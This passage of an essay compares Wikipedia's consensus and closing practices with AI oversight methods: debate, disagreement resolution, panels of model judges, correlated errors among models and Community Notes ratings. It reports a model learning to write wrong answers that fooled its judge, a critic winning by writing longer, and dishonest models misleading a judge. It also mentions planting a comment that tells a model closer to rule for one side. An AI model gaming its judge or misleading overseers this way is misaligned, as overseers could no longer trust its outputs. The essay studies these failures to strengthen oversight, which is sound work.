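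These are correlations, and people may start to write "you" because a conversation is already going badly. De Kock and Vlachos found the ordinary disputes through warning tags on articles, many of which concern neutrality, but found the escalated ones in the mediators' archive. The word most strongly linked to not escalating was "npov" ("neutral point of view"), probably more because of this difference in sources than because of any calming effect. The difference could also have distorted the result for policy citations.

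The language of the comments only weakly predicted whether a dispute would escalate. On a measure of how well a model catches escalations without raising false alarms, random guessing scored 0.12, the best model scored 0.40, and a model based on how toxic the comments sounded scored 0.14. Editors can apparently challenge each other bluntly and still settle a dispute.

The finding about policy citations is awkward for a system where closers weigh arguments by policy. One explanation is that editors cite rules once they have given up on persuading each other and are writing for the closer. An AI model talking to a reviewer might therefore do better to propose a compromise first and save its list of rules for the closer. But it shouldn't hedge just to avoid conflict, since the reviewer needs to know how confident it is.

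### Does "consensus" hide decisions by insiders?

In *End decision-making by "consensus"*, Larry Sanger argues that Wikipedia should stop using the word "consensus". He says that in the project's early days, editors who disagreed about the facts could still agree on a text that described each view fairly, and this agreement was the consensus. As the community grew, he says, some people refused to let others have their say. He argues that editors now pick a winning view and call it the consensus, and that the choice "ultimately turns on which side boasts the most senior editors and administrators".

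A reader replied on Sanger's site that one dictionary defines consensus as a position reached by a group as a whole "or by majority will". Sanger answered that a group can have a consensus only if it could also fail to reach one. Wikipedia's procedure meets that condition, because closers can and do find "no consensus". His stronger point is that the word often suggests more agreement than there is. "Prevailing outcome", one of his alternatives, would be a more accurate label for the decision about the supplement, which eight of 12 participants opposed.

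His claim about power is more serious. Defenders can point out that the closer comes from outside the discussion, gives reasons in public and can face a review. In a list of 80 challenged RfC closings, kept by hand and probably incomplete, editors upheld 40% and changed or withdrew 25%. Closing is also fairly spread out on English Wikipedia, where the busiest closer handled 352 RfCs, less than 9% of those formally closed.

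Evidence from Chinese Wikipedia gives Sanger more support. *Who Decides What Stays and Why* (Gao and Ji, 2026) examines 47,030 article deletion discussions from 2020 to 2024. In 2023 one administrator made 89.9% of the decisions, not counting discussions reopened for more comments. In 2020 the share of cases that ended in deletion ranged from 53% to 90% depending on who closed them. Closers may choose different kinds of cases, which could explain some of that range. More than a quarter of deletions came with no explicit reason, so the losing side had nothing specific to challenge.

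Even there, closers seldom went against the participants openly. Among 5,920 cases with at least two identifiable votes, they overrode a clear majority in 4% to 13% of them each year. The two busiest closers did so about equally often, but one leaned toward deleting articles and the other toward keeping them. The discussions typically had only two participants, so the results may not apply to a large RfC.

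Neither study tested the core of Sanger's claim, that the side with more senior editors wins. Researchers could test this by giving the same discussions to several closers and hiding the usernames from half of the closers. Closers whom Im and colleagues interviewed did suggest that status affects who dares to close a dispute, and some admitted to thinking about "Wikipolitics".

Sanger suggests replacing the process with votes by randomly chosen editors with verified identities. This would make it harder to win by bringing in friends or fake accounts, but it wouldn't by itself make the voters read the two medical reviews. He also proposes that the parties spend at least 24 hours trying to agree on exactly what they disagree about. Wikipedia could adopt this without changing anything else.

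### What an AI system could copy

Two AI models could attempt that last step in seconds. In the case of the coding agent and the anonymized customer records, "Does the rule cover anonymized copies?" is a better question than "Did the agent misbehave?", which tends to start an argument about blame. Someone can answer the question about the rule, and the answer will help with the next case. If the two sides can't agree on the question, the closer should write it before reading their arguments, so as not to have to improvise as the 2022 panel did.

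The closer should be someone with no stake in the answer. That rules out the reviewer who marked the model wrong, and it probably rules out another copy of the model. The closing statement should then record:

- the question and the outcome
- the evidence and arguments that decided it
- the arguments that the closer discounted, and why
- the strongest argument on the losing side
- what new evidence would justify reopening the question.

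Wikipedia preserves dissent without extra effort because the whole discussion stays on the page. AI developers often lose it when they combine reviewers' ratings by majority vote, as Fazelpour and Fleisher pointed out. A 51 to 49 split produces the same training label as a unanimous vote. Developers could instead keep the split and the reviewers' reasons, and leave out of training any question on which the closer found no consensus. This would avoid training the model to give confident answers to questions its reviewers were still disputing.

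Leaving a matter open only works if everyone knows what happens in the meantime. Each type of dispute therefore needs a default, as on Wikipedia, and each case needs a named person to close it and a date. Otherwise, everyone could avoid the disputes that most need a decision. The argument for this procedure is again by analogy.

### Could a language model be the closer?

A language model might clear many of the stale RfCs that people avoid because they are long or unpleasant. It could read 2,375 comments without tiring, and it has no Wikipedia career that anyone could threaten. The English Wikipedia's ban of March 2026, as quoted by 404 Media, covers "article content", so it may not apply to closing statements.

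Editors have reasons to be cautious about AI. In August 2025 they rejected Jimmy Wales's proposal to use it for reviews. According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025), a sample response from ChatGPT misidentified policies, suggested sources that did not exist and recommended press releases, which the policies prohibit. This was one response from a model that is now well over a year old, so it is weak evidence about current models. But a closer who misunderstands the policies will also give weight to the wrong arguments.

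Researchers have mostly asked models to predict how discussions turn out. *An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment* (2024), for example, includes a prompt instructing a language model to read a Wikipedia dispute and predict, as a single number between 0 and 1, whether it will escalate. The paper has a similar prompt for debates about deleting articles. Such a number could help decide which discussions need a mediator, but it could not close a dispute, because it would give the losing side no reasons to examine.

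Accurate predictions could even be a bad sign in a closer. A model trained on Chinese Wikipedia's decisions from 2023 would mostly learn to imitate one administrator, including any tendency to delete too much. If senior editors win more often than their arguments justify, a model could also learn to favor them, and that would raise its test score.

A better test would use recent RfCs that the model could not have seen in training, with the closing statements removed. Several experienced closers would decide each case independently, and researchers would check whether the model agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another. The researchers would also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the usernames or the order of the comments, or add ten more people saying "it works for me". If the outcome changed, the model would be responding to something other than the arguments.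 They should also add a comment that instructs the model to rule for one side, since participants will try this.

Until a model passes such a test, it could safely group the arguments, check whether each cited source supports its claim, and draft a summary that links every point to a comment. The model judges in *From Evidence to Judgment* were fairly good at checking sources this way. A person would still weigh the arguments, sign the closing statement, and answer anyone who challenged it.

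## Having models argue or agree before a judge

On a talk page, editors can change their minds as they look for wording that both sides accept. If they fail, an RfC leaves the decision to a closer. Researchers have tried versions of both on AI models. In debate, two models defend opposing answers and a judge picks one. In disagreement resolution, the models look for the source of their disagreement and may change their answers before the judge sees the result. Debate relies on the judge to recognize the better argument, while disagreement resolution relies mostly on the models to correct each other.

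### The argument for debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

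The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose two models are asked where to go on vacation, and one suggests Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better until the first model points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the objections the models select as most important, not a full comparison of the two places.

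The same approach can check an answer that nobody could check in full. Suppose a model gives the number of primes below one million. It must also give the number below 500,000. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half of the range must be wrong too, and the opponent identifies which half. They continue to halve the disputed range, and after about 20 steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

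This works only if the opponent can find the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original theory let the honest debater simulate an exponential number of steps, which no real model could do. They designed protocols that an honest debater can win with far fewer steps, even against a dishonest one with no such limit. No proof can guarantee that a human judge will understand the last step, or accept it if it contradicts what they already believe. Irving and colleagues listed both problems among their concerns.

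In the main experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a program that could see nothing else. With six random pixels, the program identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time otherwise.

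Holding debaters to a fixed position makes lying harder because a liar can't adapt its story. It also penalizes an honest model that notices its own mistake, since a debater that switches arguments loses. The original debate proposal let both models start with the same answer, but many later experiments assigned them opposite answers, so one model always had to defend something false.

### Mixed results with model judges

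Much of the early support for debate came from tests in which the debaters could read a passage but the judge could not, including a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that some of the gain came from the debaters finding evidence. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and others, 2024) tested weak judges on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Debate did little better than the judge answering alone when nothing was hidden from the judge.

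Elasky and colleagues studied when debate does help. One model proposed a solution to a coding problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate improved the verdicts for three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critique to read. One of these judges did some checking of its own in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, and in 16–31% with one.

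Five combinations are too few to establish a rule. The study also found that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave almost all of the benefit with less work.

Debate may be more valuable during training, when a model has thousands of chances to learn what fools its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. But in early runs, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing more. The researchers fixed this by limiting the length of its critiques, with caps of up to 150 words proving effective.

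### How disagreement resolution works

Jiang and colleagues based disagreement resolution on human mediation, where a mediator helps the parties reach agreement themselves. It goes like this:

1. Two models answer the same question independently and explain their reasoning.
2. If their answers differ, each reads the other's answer and reasoning.
3. Each lists the specific conflicts between them, such as a different number or an unstated assumption, and says who has the stronger case on each. The aim is to find the crux, meaning the disputed premise or step that the disagreement depends on.
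4. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and reports low, medium or high confidence.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until they agree, up to five times.
6. The judge reads the result and gives a final answer. It may reject an answer that both models support.

One of their examples is a puzzle that asks for 24 using each of the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7 once. Claude Sonnet 4 found the solution, (3 + 3/7) × 7. GPT-4o offered 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. The crux is whether each solution uses all four numbers, and a judge who couldn't solve the puzzle can settle that by counting. When the same two models debated the puzzle, GPT-4o had to defend its answer throughout, and it repeated that answer even after Claude pointed out the missing 7.

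The process can end in three ways. In a truth consensus, both models settle on the right answer. In an agreement trap, both settle on a wrong one. In a disagreement collapse, they still disagree when their turns run out. This can happen because neither model changes its answer, or because they persuade each other at the same time and swap answers.

Let *T* be the probability of a truth consensus, *D* the probability of a disagreement collapse, and *q* the judge's average chance of choosing correctly between the two answers after a collapse. Let *a* be the small chance that the judge rejects a joint answer, and *d* the small chance that it picks neither answer when the models disagree. The judge's accuracy is then approximately

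(1 − *a*)*T* + (1 − *d*)*qD*.

The agreement trap adds nothing to this sum, because a judge who accepts a wrong joint answer is wrong.

Suppose 60% of discussions end in a truth consensus, 30% in an agreement trap and 10% in a collapse, and ignore *a* and *d*. The final answer will be right 65% of the time if the judge guesses after a collapse (*q* = 0.5), and only 70% of the time if the judge is perfect. In debate the models never agree, so *D* is 1 and accuracy equals *q*. Replacing the guessing judge with the perfect one would raise accuracy from 50% to 100%.

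If *q* is the same under both protocols, disagreement resolution is better whenever the share of correct joint answers is greater than *q*. An overseer could estimate both numbers on questions with known answers before choosing a protocol.

### What the experiment found

Jiang and colleagues took expert-level multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and kept 620 on which two models gave different answers and exactly one was right. They used two pairs of models, with two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, as judges. For comparison, the judges also answered alone, and with two opinions from models that never saw each other's arguments. The table gives average accuracy, and the last row shows the score for always trusting the better model of the pair.

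| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent opinions | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better model, no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

The jump from 19.6% to 49.2% doesn't show that debate is useful, because a judge who hears two answers, one of them right, can score 50% by tossing a coin. With debate, the judges did no better than that, and they scored below 50% in seven of the 12 combinations of models, judge and question set. This is evidence that *q* can fall below ½ for weak judges, contrary to Jiang and colleagues' assumption. If it does, debate would be an even worse choice for those judges.

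Two independent opinions also beat debate by almost eight points. Having models argue for fixed sides therefore seems to have made the answers harder to judge, perhaps because five rounds of confident argument made the wrong answer seem better supported than it was.

The advantage of disagreement resolution over debate depends heavily on the models. It was 21.3 points for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking but only 4.3 points for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and for the second pair, two independent opinions did better than either method. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its recorded moves, so the outcome depended mostly on Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude's first answer, which the overseer already had, was right on 63.6% of the disputed questions, but after the two models discussed them, the judges were right on only about 38%.

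An overseer who always trusted the better model would have scored 64.6% without any discussion or judge. The better model would have been easy to identify, because the same model in each pair was ahead on all three question sets. To test whether this imbalance explained their results, Jiang and colleagues discarded questions at random until each model was right about half the time, so that always trusting one model would score about 50%. Disagreement resolution then averaged 58.8% and debate 42.4%, although on Humanity's Last Exam disagreement resolution scored below 50% in three of four cases. Disagreement resolution therefore helps when neither model is clearly better, provided that the questions aren't too far beyond both of them.

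Disagreement resolution also helped most when the judge was weak. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but lost by about three points with the stronger ones. This pattern fits the formula, because a better judge raises *q* and has few collapses to apply it to. But the evidence comes from one pair of models.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the exact percentages probably won't hold for current models. But the comparison between the share of correct joint answers and *q* will still apply.

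### The agreement trap

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the two models reached a joint answer in 607 of 619 completed discussions. The judge accepted 605 of these, although its instructions allowed it to override the models. Its accuracy on each question set implies that at least 215 of the accepted answers, more than a third, were wrong.

This is a serious weakness in an oversight method. After a debate, the judge at least knows that someone objects, but in an agreement trap the model that had the right answer has withdrawn its objection, and the judge sees two capable models giving the same answer with tidy reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's instructions were to look for logical coherence instead of relying on its knowledge of the subject, and a wrong answer can be coherent.

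The models' reported confidence wouldn't have helped much. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" confidence as 75%, "medium" as 50% and "low" as 25%, and calculated the average squared error, where lower is better. The models scored between 0.07 and 0.14 when they kept or moved to the right answer, and between 0.41 and 0.55 when they kept or moved to the wrong one. The paper treats the low scores as good calibration. But a model that said "high" every time would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong, so these figures mostly show that the models were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

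The experiment also assumed that the models were honestly looking for the truth. Jiang and colleagues told one model to flatter the other, or to resist agreeing with it, and accuracy on GPQA hardly changed. But neither instruction told a model to deliberately argue for a false answer. Jiang and colleagues accept that a dishonest model would threaten both protocols, but the risk may be greater in disagreement resolution, because if a dishonest model persuades its partner, neither model will warn the judge.

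Wikipedia editors can also agree on a mistake, as when two of them settle on a sentence that misrepresents its source. But anyone who knows better can reopen the discussion years later. With only two models and a judge, no one else comes along later to correct the mistake, and adding a third model may not help if the models tend to make the same mistakes (correlated errors).

### Human judges

People can respond to arguments differently than models do, particularly on subjects they already have opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, judged 121 factual claims. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against a claim. In others, one copy argued a randomly assigned side. The judges could question the models in both cases.

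Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Both groups of judges gained about seven points from debate, but the skeptical group also improved with a single adviser. For that group, debate's advantage over a single adviser was small and could have been due to chance.

A single adviser did the most damage when it argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one. These judges kept the correct answer only 49.3% of the time. A debate always includes someone arguing for the correct answer, which probably explains much of its advantage. The experiment also put single advisers at some disadvantage by making them argue for the wrong side about half the time. An ordinary chatbot that picks its own answer would be wrong less often, though its users would still hear only one side.

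In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 507 people and ten less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The debate group happened to start lower, so part of its gain may be a return to the average.

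The results from Carro and colleagues also suggest how to use several judges. When they combined the judgments of small groups by vote, debate raised the groups' accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not raise accuracy further, so judges should probably read a debate separately and vote. More confident judges were also right more often. Of all the judges who read a debate on the claim in question, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

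Weaker models were less dependable as judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The benefit to human judges therefore doesn't show that a company can safely replace them with a cheap model.

### When agreement among models is stable

Models that agree on an answer in one round may change it in the next. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three models that answer 17, 17 and 13. After they exchange reasoning, one of the first two notices an error, and the majority answer becomes 13. In the paper's tests, Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, changed 64 of 100 answers on a general knowledge test after seeing other models' reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 changed one.

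The Aegean system accepts an answer only after enough models have kept supporting it for a set number of rounds. It then stops immediately, without waiting for the slowest model. This made it between 1.2 and 20 times faster than existing methods, with accuracy within 2.5% of theirs.

Stable agreement can still be wrong. The formal guarantee that answers never get worse assumes that a model shown several solutions can match the best of them. The models that Jiang and colleagues tested often failed to do this. Moves from the right answer to the wrong one made up 16% to 36% of each model's actions.

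*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares 3,211 group discussions between models that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one. Reasoning errors were equally common in the failures and the successes, at 35%. But the models agreed too early in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes, and stuck with a wrong framing of the problem in 60% and 8% respectively. Many of the failures began in the second round, when the models first saw each other's answers.

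The contrast may be exaggerated, because the labels for the failed discussions were based partly on summaries of what had gone wrong, and agreement looks premature once the answer is known to be wrong. Comparing different setups on the same questions gave a stronger result. Letting models search for evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Increasing the group size from three to seven models made no significant difference.

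Requiring models to agree can make their verdicts less accurate. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate before giving a verdict. Copies in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time when they were free to disagree and 53.8% of the time when the panel had to agree. Forced agreement lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Telling a panel to "reach consensus" is therefore risky, and "no agreement" should always be an acceptable result, as it is for an editor closing a request for comment (RfC).

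### Choosing a protocol and checking the result

No experiment has compared all of these options on the same questions, so the following choices are partly a matter of judgment:

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
| --- | --- |
| A source, calculation or test can settle the question | Run the check before any discussion |
| The judge can't follow the arguments, and the models are honest and about equally good | Disagreement resolution |
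| The judge can follow and check the arguments, or one model may be trying to mislead | Debate, with short statements |
| One model is clearly better than the other | The better model's answer and one critique of it |

Talk pages and RfCs also suggest a combination in which models first try to resolve their disagreement, then debate any question on which they still differ. With the models that Jiang and colleagues tested, this would have sent only 12 of 619 questions to debate, and the agreement traps would not have been among them. It would be better to hold a debate whenever a model gives up its original answer without naming a specific error in it. A fresh copy of that model, or preferably a different model, could then argue for the abandoned answer. This proposal is untested.

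A human judge should therefore see each model's first answer as well as the joint one. If a model changed its answer, the judge should look for a reason that anyone can confirm, such as "My sum left out a 7", rather than one like "The other analysis is more thorough". The judge should then test the crux with a source or a calculation, even if the models now agree about it.

Nobody can do this for every answer, but random checks of joint answers would show how common agreement traps are. If 5% of joint answers are wrong, a check of 50 has a 92% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. At the rate implied by the GPT-4o-mini results, about 18 of the 50 would be wrong.

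The judge will also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates two kinds of failure: a check may miss a false claim even when the judge does it properly, and the judge may do the check incorrectly. Suppose the first happens with at most 20% of false claims and the second in at most 10% of checks. A false claim then has at most a 30% chance of surviving one check, and less than a 3% chance of surviving three independent ones. To make the checks independent, the judge could look up the source, redo the calculation and ask someone who hasn't seen the discussion, rather than reread the same argument three times.

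## Checking that agreement is independent: duplicate accounts, similar models and opposed raters

Several judges catch more mistakes than one only if they can err separately. How much a second judge's agreement should raise our confidence in an answer depends on how likely that judge would be to agree if the answer were wrong. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and a second model would endorse it 90% of the time if it is right. If that model would endorse a wrong answer only 30% of the time, its endorsement raises the chance to 87.5%. If it would also endorse a wrong answer 90% of the time, the chance stays at 70%.

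An overseer who counts agreeing models therefore needs to know whether they could have disagreed. Wikipedia's editors have the same problem with accounts.

### Sockpuppets and recruited supporters

A sockpuppet is an extra account that someone uses to deceive other editors, for example by posing as a second supporter in a discussion. Wikipedia allows people several accounts for honest reasons, such as running a bot or editing from a public computer, but forbids using one account to back up another.

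Recruiting real people can distort a discussion in much the same way. Wikipedia's canvassing guideline lets editors publicize a discussion if they do it openly, with a neutral message, to a limited audience that doesn't lean toward one side. They may notify everyone who took part in an earlier discussion, but they may not notify only the people who agreed with them or email those people privately. A charge of canvassing led to Larry Sanger's ban.

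An editor who suspects sockpuppets files a report with links to particular edits. Investigators then compare the accounts' habits, such as odd phrases, spelling mistakes, hours of activity and which arguments they join. A small group of trusted editors, called checkusers, can also see the accounts' recent IP addresses and browser details, but they need a good reason to look. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. Students at one university may share an IP address, and one person's phone and laptop may have different addresses.

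Closers mostly rely on what they can see in the discussion. Other editors often tag comments from accounts with few other edits and strike out those of confirmed sockpuppets. Weighing arguments instead of counting votes also protects closers somewhat against duplicate accounts, though less when both sides have good arguments.

If editors can't tell whether several accounts belong to one person or to several people with similar habits, the Arbitration Committee lets them treat the accounts as one person when resolving a dispute. This rule would suit AI agents well. One operator could run five agents that write in different styles and connect from different places, and it might never be possible to prove that the agents have the same operator. Under the rule, investigators would only need to show that the agents behave alike.

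### What five judges are worth

Suppose five judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and the majority decides. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least three are right is

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

Five identical copies of a judge that is right 70% of the time always give the same answer, so their majority is also right 70% of the time. If five such judges share one answer on half the questions and answer the other half independently, their majority is right about 77% of the time, halfway between 70% and the 84% that fully independent judges would reach.

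The effect on unanimous verdicts is much larger:

| How the judges answer | Majority is right | Unanimous verdict is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 84% | 99% |
| With a shared answer on half the questions | 77% | 74% |
| As identical copies | 70% | 70% |

In the middle row, a four-to-one verdict is right 93% of the time, more often than a unanimous one. The judges split only on questions they answered independently, while most of their unanimous verdicts come from the shared answers. Real judges' answers don't divide so neatly into shared and independent ones, and their unanimous verdicts are usually more reliable than their split ones. But an overseer who treats a unanimous verdict as nearly certain could be badly wrong.

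A standard formula from survey statistics converts a group of judges into "effective votes", the number of independent judges who would provide as much information:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent judges to 1 for identical ones. In the middle row *ρ* is 0.5, so the five judges are worth about 1.7 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the total above 1/*ρ*, or two votes.

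### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

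Some of this agreement must come from the questions, since a plausible wrong option can mislead any model. But models from the same developer gave matching wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave different wrong answers on only about four of the roughly 3,100 questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A sockpuppet investigator would treat that match as a strong lead, and an overseer can look for the same pattern without knowing how the models were built.

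Models also give higher scores to models similar to themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If two models with that accuracy are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for whether the models chose the same wrong answer and what probability each assigned to each option.

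Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

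*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on three sets of language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Because the judges shared mistakes, their nine votes were worth only about as much as 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. On the first set, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On the other two, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Unanimous verdicts on the first set were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if the judges had been independent. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes.

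That study treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Human annotators share mistakes too, with a corresponding figure of between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

Using AI judges from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Among the study's six strong models, pairs from different companies had almost the same error correlation (0.42) as pairs of Google models (0.40).

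Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of this. Suppose three judges are actually right 95% of the time and err independently, but 3% of the answers in the key are wrong. The judges will usually all be marked wrong on those questions, and their errors will appear correlated at about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding mistakes to the key barely changed the correlation among weaker judges, but a few such mistakes matter more for accurate judges because they make so few real errors.

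Strong and weak models shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small open models to the six strong ones doubled the effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The GPT, Claude and Grok panel reached 93.3% with fewer effective votes. Independent judges are worth adding only if they are also reasonably accurate. The weaker models might be more useful for flagging unanimous verdicts for review than for outvoting the stronger models.

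### Editors who disagree about politics

If similar judges share blind spots, people with opposing views should catch more of one another's mistakes, though they might also just fight. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues studied this in more than 230,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science (*The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, 2017).

Each editor received a score from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) based on how much text they had added to articles about American liberalism and conservatism. The variance of these scores among an article's editors measured how polarized the group was. A machine-learning model rated each article's quality on Wikipedia's six-grade scale.

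More polarized groups had better articles in all three subjects, after the researchers controlled for article length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. Each one-unit increase in the variance in views multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles and about 2 for the others. A full unit is a very large change, from a group with identical views to one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04, and an increase of that size would raise a political article's odds of a higher grade by about 12%.

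Polarized groups had longer, less hostile discussions and cited Wikipedia's policies more often. In De Kock and Vlachos's study of talk page disputes, policy citations were more common in disputes that escalated, so citing rules may be a sign of serious disagreement rather than failure.

The evidence has several weaknesses:

- Editors chose which articles to work on, so the people willing to work with opponents may simply be better editors.
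- The scale is a rough guide to politics. It had a correlation of 0.35 with stated party preference, among just 28 people. Someone who writes a lot about conservatism may be one of its critics.
- The quality model gave the exact grade in 63% of cases and was within one grade in 91%. It judged features of the text, so it couldn't tell whether an article was accurate or fair.

*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) examines how a faction can take over a whole language edition. It similarly notes that political differences among editors seem to have been a strength of Serbian Wikipedia.

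### Community Notes: agreement between people who usually disagree

On Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original method, named after the feature's first title. The software predicts how user *u* will rate note *n*:

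*r̂ᵤₙ* = *μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤ* · *fₙ*

- *r̂ᵤₙ* is the predicted rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful.
- *μ* is how generous raters are in general.
- *iᵤ* is how generous this particular rater is.
- *fᵤ* and *fₙ* are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.
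- *iₙ* is the helpfulness that the other terms can't explain. This is the note's score.

The software is given no information about anyone's politics. It chooses all these numbers to minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty on *μ*, *iᵤ* and *iₙ* is five times the penalty on the viewpoints, so the software attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible. Under the 2022 settings, a note appeared if its score was at least 0.40 and was labeled "not helpful" if its score was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings.

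Suppose 16 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and four have a viewpoint of +1. Let *μ* be 0.3 and *iᵤ* be zero for everyone, and ignore the penalties:

| | Note A | Note B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful ratings from the −1 group | 16 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Helpful ratings from the +1 group | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All helpful ratings | 80% | 75% |
| Note's viewpoint, *fₙ* | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's score, *iₙ* | 0.20 | 0.45 |
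| Result | Needs more ratings | Appears on X |

For note A, the equation gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the first group and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the second, which matches their ratings. Viewpoint explains most of the support for note A, so the note's score is low. Note B scores higher with fewer helpful ratings because both groups like it equally.

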